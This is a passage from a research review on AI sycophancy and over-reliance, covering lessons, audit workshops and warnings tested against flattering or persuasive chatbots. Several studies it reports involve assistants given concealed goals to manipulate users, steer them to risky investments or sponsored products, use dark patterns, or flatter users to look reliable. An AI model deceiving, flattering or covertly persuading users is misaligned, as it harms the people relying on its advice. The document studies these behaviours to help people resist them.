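A demonstration could also make the problem personal if viewers then describe a quarrel of their own from both sides. If a woman who is angry with her sister about a party sees the assistant support both of them equally warmly, she will find it harder to believe that it flatters only other people. To describe her sister's side, she would also have to think about what her sister might say, and so supply some of what the assistant's first reply left out.

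Knowing that an assistant flatters helps less when the user doesn't know what it has left out. People who watch a clip of an assistant praising a hopeless business plan can't learn from it which facts were missing when they asked about a pension. One student in the experiment by Bo and colleagues said it was easy to spot wrong information in a familiar field, but couldn't tell whether the chatbots in the experiment had given any. Two others said they always ask chatbots for alternatives or for the drawbacks of their ideas. That can bring out missing points, but the user still has to judge them, and which ones appear still depends on the assistant.

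Demonstrations may also teach people to check the wrong answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, by the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026), models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is on their subject. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to make the assistant sycophantic on some questions, even though agreement earns it no direct reward. If users check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is instead to exaggerate, moving answers away from what users believe.

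Most viral failures are surprising answers, such as an assistant reporting a time of ten minutes for a run that lasted a few seconds. Viewers who learn from these failures to check answers that sound absurd may be no more likely to check a reply that tells them they were right.

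## Lessons that teach people how assistants fail

People who watch a clip of an assistant failing have to work out for themselves what to do differently. In a lesson, they can learn what to do and practise on mistakes that sound reasonable. Researchers have tried lessons ranging from a four-minute text to a two-week workshop, mostly with small groups. Some changed how people used an assistant. But a lesson can also make people reject good advice, so evaluations need to count both the bad advice people accept and the good advice they reject.

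### Two error rates

Over-reliance and under-reliance are separate rates, and each has its own denominator:

- **Over-reliance** = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given
- **Under-reliance** = right advice rejected ÷ right advice given

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an assistant that is right about 80 of them. Rejecting its answer means giving the opposite one. A lesson might then have this effect:

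| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 14 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 17.5% |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

The lesson halves over-reliance, but the person's total score stays at 80 because they catch six more wrong answers and reject six more right ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have got the same score.

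If the assistant is right a share *a* of the time, and O and U are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, then on yes-or-no questions:

accuracy = a(1 − U) + (1 − a)(1 − O)

With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by four percentage points to offset each one-point rise in under-reliance. At 95% accuracy, it has to fall by nineteen. General distrust therefore does more harm as assistants improve. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a nurse checking doses might be willing to reject several correct answers to catch one dangerous one.

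*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several types of data, shows how a total score can mislead. The AI was right in 75% of cases. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected about 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they were only slightly better than random at choosing what to reject. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of data raised the share of advice they handled correctly from 61.8% to 66.9%. This share rose because they followed the AI more often, which helps when it is usually right, and not because they had become better at recognising mistakes. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

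### A short text with screenshots of mistakes

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a text that contained something close to lay demonstrations. The participants were 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school. The control group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other group read the same introduction, then explanations of how the model predicts text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

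Each pupil then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, which came with screenshots of GPT-4o's answers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils decided whether to use the answer, and those who declined chose from four other options.

On average, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The researchers had picked answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader should notice. In one answer, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted its conclusion.

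Pupils who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of its right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant increase. Overall, they made the right decision about ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the control group.

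The title's claim that the text does not reduce over-reliance goes further than the evidence. The study had so few pupils that the 95% interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The increase in under-reliance is also imprecise, with an interval of 2 to 33 points.

The results fit a general aversion to ChatGPT better than Puppart and Aru suggest. They doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well as raising under-reliance. Over-reliance did fall a little, and the interval includes a fall as large as the rise in under-reliance.

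The way the experiment measured under-reliance may also have exaggerated the harm. When a pupil declined ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options, to stop pupils from automatically saying no and solving every puzzle themselves. A pupil who declined a right answer just to try the puzzle alone therefore counted as under-relying and could no longer answer correctly. A text about using ChatGPT wisely might have encouraged more pupils to try puzzles alone. The control group had read about ChatGPT's strengths and little else, which may have made them unusually willing to accept its answers.

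Pupils who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one. Across the two groups, pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A lesson that taught pupils to reject every wrong answer would have eliminated over-reliance but still left most of these puzzles unsolved.

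Thinking for longer had mixed results too. Pupils who spent more time on ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to reject more of them, but the same was true of its right answers. These are only correlations, and pupils may have spent longest on the puzzles they found hardest. Still, they give little support to the advice to slow down.

Other short texts have done better, and Puppart and Aru cite two. A five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a warning by Chiang and Yin that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. These studies used simulated AI systems, whereas Puppart and Aru used real ChatGPT answers, which people may trust differently. Puppart and Aru suggest that future lessons should also describe the tasks where assistants are reliable, so that pupils learn when to accept an answer.

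### A workshop on what to do with a poor answer

Pupils who doubt an answer also need a way to get a better one. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop on this at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They discussed common problems in answers as a class, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

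Two days later, pupils used an AI assistant, usually GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems that had not appeared in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the assistant needed. For instance, a prompt might ask why a plant died without mentioning that it had stood in a dark cupboard. The researchers didn't tell the pupils that some prompts were incomplete.

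The final sample contained 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

| Outcome | No workshop | Workshop | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% | Yes |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% | No |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 | Yes, but only narrowly |

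The pupils who had attended were also better at judging whether the assistant's answers were correct. The most encouraging result is that, even when they had started with a poor prompt, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after a disappointing answer, and those who did so more often tended to write better final answers.

It is less clear that the workshop taught pupils to tell good prompts from bad ones. They also accepted slightly fewer complete prompts, and a statistical test of whether they had become more selective was inconclusive. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had.

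Pupils who hadn't attended the workshop scored about four points lower out of 20 on problems where they replaced a complete prompt than on problems where they kept one. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop, presumably because they wrote better replacements. Such practice could make under-reliance less harmful even if pupils still rejected good prompts just as often.

The school assigned whole classes to the groups by timetable rather than at random, so the workshop classes may have had better science pupils or teachers to begin with. The analysis treated pupils as independent even though they had joined the experiment as classes, which can make differences look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils in the workshop group had to turn up twice to be included, while those in the control group had to turn up only once, so the workshop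 group may have contained more conscientious pupils. That could help explain a one-point difference in the final score, but it seems less likely to explain a doubling of follow-up questions.

Clerc and colleagues did not calculate over-reliance, meaning how often participants accepted wrong advice, and they explicitly excluded the detection of sycophancy. A pupil who notices that an answer about photosynthesis is incomplete has a goal to check it against, but someone an assistant has just told they were right to walk out of a family dinner may not notice anything missing.

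### Training people to ask for disagreement

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained people to deal with sycophancy. The 60 participants were adults, about 50 years old on average, with little chatbot experience. For each imagined survival situation, they ranked items by usefulness on their own, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They completed two situations before the training and two after.

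All 60 participants first watched a short video on AI literacy that included a warning about sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them five general tips for writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for their own bias and for signs that the assistant was agreeing with them, and received five tips aimed at sycophancy. These included keeping personal assumptions out of prompts, explicitly asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The advice fits the finding by Dubois and colleagues that assistants respond far less sycophantically to questions than to statements of opinion.

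Participants needed good advice, since their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen. But the assistant tended to give worse advice to participants with worse rankings. Each extra wrong item in a participant's list was associated with about a quarter of an extra wrong item in the assistant's. Final rankings were less accurate when the assistant repeated more of the participant's mistakes.

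The training against sycophancy had one clear effect. Compared with the general tips, it cut by 74% the odds that the assistant would put a participant's wrong item in the same position as the participant did, although the 95% interval runs from 27% to 91%. The assistant also became less likely to rank the wrong items in the same order as the participant, but some of that change may have been a return to normal, because the group that received this training had started with unusually close agreement on order.

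The assistant still repeated participants' wrong items about as often as before, but in different positions. Neither kind of training clearly improved the final rankings. With 60 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but it offers no evidence that less copying led to better decisions.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a participant's mention of an item may be enough to make the assistant more likely to repeat it, without any tendency to please. If this is the main cause, asking the assistant to be critical would help only partly, because the user's list would still be in the conversation. Asking for the assistant's ranking before revealing one's own might work better, but the experiment did not test this separately.

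Because everyone watched the first video, the experiment can't show what the warning about sycophancy achieved by itself. It compares two sets of prompting tips. Like the workshop in France, the experiment gave people something to do, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used banners only to tell people what to worry about. In both lessons, people's conversations with the assistant changed more clearly than the quality of their final work.

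### Watching a failure or finding one

People who make a demonstration learn things that viewers don't. Someone who films an assistant praising a silent recording as a song has had to think of the test and decide what a sensible reply would be. Anyone who tries several recordings will probably also see sensible replies that the finished clip leaves out. Seeing those replies could help prevent under-reliance, because they show how often the assistant gets things right.

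Youth workshops have turned this sort of testing into a lesson. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week workshop with 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15. The teenagers built small games that used machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and then tested one another's games. New testers took over every five minutes and recorded each attempt. They found, for example, that a game meant to recognise basketball moves repeatedly misidentified the moves of players six feet tall or more.

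In interviews before and after the workshop, the teenagers examined deliberately faulty image classifiers and an image generator. In one classifier's training pictures, every pencil appeared with a hand and no other drawing tool did, so the classifier labelled a hand-held marker as a pencil. After the workshop, each teenager suggested an average of 12.8 possible problems with the data or the model's design, up from 6.9. The number who noticed possible bias in the image generator's pictures rose from 9 to 12.

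The teenagers clearly had more to say about why systems fail, but the researchers did not check whether their explanations were right. The study also had no control group, and the teenagers had built classifiers as well as tested them, so auditing may not have caused the change.

*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later workshop that helped 14 teenagers run a much larger audit of the image model behind TikTok's AI filters. During early experiments, one of them found that the prompt "tennis player" turned a picture of a Black woman into a white woman, while "basketball player" turned her into a Black man. Many people would have posted such striking results. The group used them to form a hypothesis about stereotypes and designed an audit to test it.

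The audit had five steps:

1. **Form a hypothesis.** A researcher combined several of the teenagers' ideas into one claim, that the model reinforces stereotypes of gender and race in different occupations.
2. **Choose inputs.** The teenagers picked 25 occupations and wrote four prompts for each, such as "a tired carpenter". The researchers supplied 12 photographs of people.
3. **Run the tests.** Every prompt with every photograph made 1,200 tests, all with the same settings.
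4. **Analyse the results.** Small groups decided what to count. One group thought "older" was too subjective and counted wrinkles and grey hair instead.
5. **Report them.** Most groups made TikTok videos, and one made slides.

The researchers also analysed the same images and reached similar conclusions. For carpenters, one pair of teenagers counted 91.7% of the pictures as men, and the researchers counted 94% as masculine. The teenagers had also noticed changes in age, which were not part of the hypothesis. By the researchers' count, the filter changed signs of age in 47% of the pictures and apparent race in only 13%. The tennis player example showed a real problem, but a viewer who saw only that example would probably have overestimated how often the filter changed people's race.

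This is much more than most classes could manage. The teenagers spent 28 hours on the programme over two weeks, and in the first week, small groups working separately averaged about 30 tests each, too few to support strong conclusions. CRAFT's *How can I audit the algorithms behind everyday social media filters?*, a high-school lesson, saves time by giving pupils ready-made inputs and outputs from a TikTok filter. They still form hypotheses and analyse the data, but they don't run the tests.

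One workshop measured how the teenagers explained faults, and the other measured how they conducted an audit. Neither measured whether they later accepted less wrong advice or rejected more right advice. Both workshops also concerned classifiers and image filters, which don't persuade users through conversation. Learning to spot stereotypes about carpenters might not help a teenager question a chatbot that agrees a teacher has been unfair.

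Testing can also teach people to look only for failures. In interviews after the first workshop, nine of the 13 teenagers talked about trying to break the systems. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to break a system will find many failures and may conclude that it hardly ever works. An audit with inputs chosen in advance reduces this risk because participants record the ordinary results in the same spreadsheet as the bad ones.

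*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after an interactive lesson. In its tutorial, LLMimic, people play a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the reply that would earn the higher reward. Of 274 adults, about half used the tutorial and the others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel.

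Compared with the other lesson, the tutorial cut the odds that the chatbot would persuade someone by 42%, though the 95% interval runs from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. In the banner experiment, by contrast, warnings lowered trust without clearly reducing influence.

The result doesn't show that doing works better than watching, because the tutorial's content may have mattered more than its format. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals, while the video was about history. A smaller proportion of people also donated to the charity after the tutorial, which many would not call an improvement. To compare the formats fairly, researchers would have to show one group a set of failures, let another group find the same failures themselves, and measure both groups' error rates.

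### Knowing about AI and judging yourself

People who know more about AI can be worse at judging how well they are using it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes and colleagues asked people to solve logic problems with an AI assistant and estimate their scores. Participants generally overestimated. Those with greater AI literacy were more confident, but their estimates were less accurate.

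This correlation doesn't show that lessons make people overconfident, since people who already feel sure of themselves may be more likely to learn about AI. But it is a reason not to judge a lesson by asking people how much they have learned. Puppart and Aru's pupils said the longer text had taught them more about using ChatGPT wisely, yet they made no better decisions about its answers. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own understanding and use of AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with their final scores, perhaps partly because the questionnaire was not designed for their age group.

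Overconfidence could undo some of a lesson's benefit. A person who has learned that chatbots invent court cases and flatter bad business plans may feel well prepared, and so check less carefully when a chatbot agrees with them about something else.

Telling people when they are wrong might help them learn how much to rely on an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned the right answer after each question. After only a few rounds, they adjusted how much they relied on an assistant according to its accuracy. A teacher could give similar feedback by having pupils accept or reject a series of answers, then showing them how often they accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones. In ordinary use, people seldom get such clear feedback. They often ask about things they don't know,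 and when a job application fails, they can't tell whether the assistant's advice was to blame.

### Whether relying less is the right aim

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 participants, an ordinary assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together and improved accuracy, even though on average it agreed with users and flattered them in all 30 decision tasks. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, made in many lessons about AI failures, that people would be better off if a flattering assistant influenced them less.

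The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was at least marginally significant in only ten. The one task with marginally significant evidence of the opposite was about how much to pay for two bags of coffee. People moved about a tenth of a standard deviation away from their initial leaning, whichever way they had leaned, so the assistant was not simply pushing everyone towards one answer.

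Useful information seems to explain much of this. People's choices converged more when the assistant stated more facts or gave a greater share of opposing arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Chat length made no detectable difference. Of the three measures of sycophancy (agreement, flattery and the balance of arguments for and against the user's leaning), the balance of arguments was the most closely related to convergence and flattery the least. Someone who stopped listening to an assistant because it said "great question" would therefore be reacting to the wrong sign, and might miss a fact that would have improved their decision.

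But convergence isn't always an improvement. Only seven of the 30 tasks had answers the researchers classed as objectively correct, such as estimating a tax bill. In others, participants decided how much money to give a stranger or judged a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Giving away a little less after talking to an assistant doesn't make a person's decision more or less correct. None of the tasks involved judging the participant's own behaviour in a quarrel.

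A lesson might also have helped participants in the experiment, who did not fully allow for the bias of the extra-sycophantic assistant. Infrequent users of AI converged less than frequent ones. If experience explains this difference, a lesson might teach newcomers what frequent users have learned, but sooner. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not test any training.

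Such a lesson would aim to help people get better advice from an assistant, not to make them trust it less in general. It could teach them to ask for the strongest case against their own view, since people moved further from their starting positions in conversations with more opposing arguments. Koyuturk and colleagues gave participants similar advice and saw no clear improvement in their final rankings, so the idea is promising but has little evidence yet.

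People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, whether or not the task had a correct answer. Their accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer, which gave them some grounds for confidence. On the other tasks, neither they nor the researchers could check whether their added confidence was justified.

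## Warnings that did reduce an assistant's persuasion

Warnings have worked better against assistants that try to change a person's mind. In several experiments from 2026, a short notice or an alert during the chat cut an assistant's persuasive effect by a quarter to more than three-quarters. Several other labels, notices and briefings in the same group of experiments had no clear effect. These assistants mostly argued about politics or steered people towards a hidden goal, whereas the flattering assistant in the banner experiment told people they were right about a quarrel.

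### Disclosing an intention to persuade

Orchinik and Rand showed people a four-sentence warning before they talked to an assistant about politics. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". They also read that people can prompt models "to persuade or manipulate", and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. The control group saw no warning.

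Participants gave an opinion, had at least three exchanges with a model that was trying to change that opinion, and then answered the same questions again. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, for example that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE".

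Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 60%. Measured in points, the reduction was about 2 on a 100-point scale, which is only about a quarter of the control group's average change of 8.4 points. The two calculations weight the topics differently, which may explain the mismatch, but the 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests.

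The warnings lowered general trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. This is encouraging for anyone worried that warnings make people rely on AI too little. But every assistant in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether people who read the warnings would also have rejected neutral or helpful advice.

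The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared a disclosure of intent with the kind of label that the law now requires. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has obliged companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot had instructions to win their support with facts and evidence, and to hide that aim. Only the disclosure varied:

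- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The second group saw a card for at least ten seconds, explaining that they were about to talk to "an AI chatbot, not a person". Banners above and below the chat repeated that it was AI.
- The third group saw the same card with an addition: "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions and revealed that it would conceal its goal. The banners repeated that it had instructions to change their opinion.

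Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, 13.1 in the group that saw only the AI label, and 6.3 in the third group.

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of the control group, which saw no label, remembered seeing one. The disclosure of intent did give people new information, and those who saw it rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder. They also reported arguing more against its points in their heads. They were not clearly angrier and didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

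The card combined the chatbot's aim, its methods and its instruction to hide the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. And people who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may understate how much it did so, to avoid seeming gullible.

### Warning people that the assistant leans the other way

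DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings about bias instead of intent. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation, without making up evidence.

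The control group saw only a waiting screen before the chat. A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans, for instance, read about possible "subtle biases against conservative positions".

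One of these two groups also read about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a leader of the other party. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

| Warning before the chat | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
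|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The general notice about bias had no detectable effect, and both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than it did. The stronger partisan warning also made people less likely to abandon the mistaken belief altogether. In the control group, 34% did so, compared with 22% of those who read about Altman.

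DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to study how people resisted. They counted the words people wrote and had a language model compare pairs of transcripts to judge which person was more argumentative and which more dismissive. A dismissive person might type "ok" three times and ignore the assistant. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. Like the British participants who learned of the chatbot's aim, they engaged with its case and looked for objections.

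However, they were objecting to a correction that presented the economists' consensus, so by that standard the warning increased under-reliance. The warning also slightly lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to let one challenge their opinions again. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a danger for AI fact-checking, since politicians could make an accurate assistant less persuasive just by calling it partisan.

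### A sales motive that people knew about and followed anyway

Knowing that an assistant has an ulterior motive doesn't always help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a large Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those who talked to an assistant that was trying to sell them the sponsored books.

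Another group used the same kind of assistant, but first read that it would promote certain products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each book it promoted. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-percentage-point difference from the group without the disclosure could be due to chance.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the disclosure removed about 14% of the assistant's effect, and the upper end of a rough 95% interval is only about 30%. This is good evidence that the disclosure did much less than the political disclosures that halved persuasion.

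The labels did make people about twice as good at identifying which books the assistant had favoured, though most still couldn't. The labels may have had little influence on choices because people had little to lose by picking a sponsored book. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others, and a reader who wants a thriller has little reason to refuse a good one just because someone paid to promote it.

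### Alerts inside the conversation

A warning given before a chat can't point to the specific sentences that persuade. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built DISARM, an interface that marks manipulation as it happens. They tested it on 488 Americans who asked an assistant for advice on a topic they had chosen, such as managing money. The assistant, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging the person towards risky investments.

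The 250 people in the control group used a plain chat window. The other 238 began in the same way, but after the assistant's third reply they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which also named the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, each manipulative reply was tagged as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (flattery, for example), and an explanation of how it might work on them and what hidden goal it might serve. A summary in the corner counted the tactics.

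Participants rated how true they thought a statement about their topic was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Control participants moved 15.3 points towards the belief the assistant was promoting, and those with DISARM moved 3.3, a reduction of 78%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about half of the shift to all of it.

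Smith and colleagues also found that DISARM lowered ratings of the assistant's ethics (by 0.85 standard deviations) more than people's intention to follow its advice (by 0.52). Both effects are much larger than those of the sycophancy banners, but nobody checked what participants later did with their money.

Few of the people using DISARM confronted the assistant. Of their 1,927 messages, 40% showed no resistance. Another 28% disputed the assistant's claims, but under 5% challenged its motives, as one person did by asking "are you trying to manipulate me". People who went along with the assistant more often also moved further towards its goal, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

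The assistant planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM's interface could read that plan, which it couldn't do in ordinary use. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect alerts can do in one session against an assistant that plans its tactics.

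*AI Watchdog* uses a separate model to check the text of every chat reply for five dark patterns, including sycophancy and favouritism towards a brand. When the model detects one, an animated dog beside the chat barks, and a message names the suspected pattern and asks the user a question about the exchange. In the study, 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation with an assistant that used dark patterns at ten set points.

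| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns before the chat | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| Alerts during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the group with dismissible alerts differed clearly from the control group. In one test, the assistant praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its neighbour. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of people who saw the dismissible alerts. Requiring people to write a reply had no clear extra benefit, although the researchers had expected it to help most.

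The dismissible alerts changed people's choices without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Afterwards, people who had seen the alerts rated dark patterns as no more common than the control group did. The low flagging rate may partly reflect the design, since people have little reason to flag a message that an alert has already marked. That doesn't explain the ratings of how common dark patterns were, though the groups were small.

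In the group with dismissible alerts, the dog also raised about four alarms per person on replies where the researchers had planned no manipulation, compared with nearly nine on replies where they had. Some people may simply have become reluctant to accept suggestions. The compliance rate covers only the steered suggestions, so it doesn't measure whether the alerts also put people off good advice.

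When the assistant complimented the user's taste or instincts before suggesting something, people accepted the suggestion 77% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five patterns. They flagged only 4% of these flattering messages. Both figures combine all five groups, including the people who saw no alerts, so they don't show whether the dog helped against flattery in particular.

### How the sycophancy warnings differ

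The experiments with warnings differ in at least four ways: whether the assistant works against the user or agrees with them, whether the conversation is about an outside topic or the user's own conduct, whether the warning comes before or during the chat, and whether the warning is general or specific. No experiment varied all four, so any explanation of why some warnings worked is an inference. The experiments also used different models, measures and sample sizes.

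| Warning | What people learned about the assistant | Subject | Timing | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | It may have motives to persuade | Politics | Before | Cut by about half |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, intent disclosure | It has instructions to change your opinion | Politics | Before and during | Cut by half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, partisan warnings | It leans towards the other party | Economics | Before | Cut by about a quarter |
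| DiGiuseppe and Robison, general notice | It may have some bias | Economics | Before | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | It promotes certain products | Choosing a book | Before and during | No clear change |
| Smith and colleagues | It is using a named tactic for a hidden goal | Personal advice | During | Cut by 78% |
| *AI Watchdog*, dismissible alerts | This reply may contain a named dark pattern | Travel and work | During | Compliance down 18 points |
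| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy warnings | It may agree with you when you are wrong | The user's own quarrel | During | No clear change |

The timing of the warnings explains little of the difference in their effects. The sycophancy banners stayed on screen throughout the chat and had no clear effect, while Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning only once, beforehand. DISARM had the largest effect, but it gave people far more information than any banner. *AI Watchdog*, the one study that compared the two timings directly, found a difference between the briefings and the alerts that was too small to be sure of.

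The evidence on general and specific warnings is mixed. Telling people that an assistant may be biased did not make it less persuasive, but telling them which party it favoured did. Yet Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between their general warning and the version that named the side the model would argue. Their general warning mentioned motives and manipulation, whereas the notice that failed described bias as a flaw that developers were trying to correct. A warning may not need to identify the exact trick if it gives people a reason to think the assistant is working against them.

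The most important difference may be that a sycophantic assistant appears to be on the user's side. A person who resists an assistant's argument for higher taxes keeps their original opinion and probably already knows some objections. To resist an assistant that sides with them against their sister, the same person has to give up part of their own view and think of the sister's objections themselves. If so, the extra arguing that followed the partisan warnings and the disclosure of intent would protect people from an assistant that tries to change their minds, but not from one that agrees with them. The book experiment also fits this explanation, since most shoppers had no earlier choice to defend.

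In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, some participants already supported the policy the chatbot argued for. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade depended on people's earlier support. If the disclosure does work equally well on supporters, it can make people wary even of an assistant that agrees with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that sycophancy may be harder to discount than false information because it concerns how people see themselves rather than a claim about the world. None of the studies in which warnings worked tested this, because their assistants did not judge the user's own behaviour. DISARM came closest, with advice on personal decisions. But in Marvel and Ju's experiment, warnings also failed against a sycophantic assistant that discussed politics, which again suggests that the main obstacle is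 the assistant's agreement with the user rather than a personal topic.

Differences in precision also partly explain the contrast between the warnings that succeeded and those that failed. By a rough conversion, the sycophancy warning undid about a quarter of the damage to people's willingness to make amends. The partisan warnings removed a similar share of ChatGPT's persuasion, but only their result was clear. The experiments on political and economic opinions measured each person's view before and after the chat, which removes much of the variation between people, while the sycophancy experiment measured it only afterwards. For people's feeling of being in the right, though, even the most favourable end of the sycophancy warning's estimated range fell short of the halving that a disclosure of intent achieved.

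Researchers could test the role of motive by reusing the flattering assistant from the banner experiment. It had written instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, but the banner mentioned only that it "may agree". A new group could see those instructions quoted above the chat, as the British participants did. If that group felt less sure of being in the right, vague wording would explain much of the banner's failure.

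Quoting instructions would be harder with an ordinary assistant, because its sycophancy comes largely from training and not from a prompt that anyone could display. A warning might instead use a video of the assistant backing both sides of a quarrel, which would show that its support depends on who is asking.

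## How long the effect of a warning or demonstration lasts

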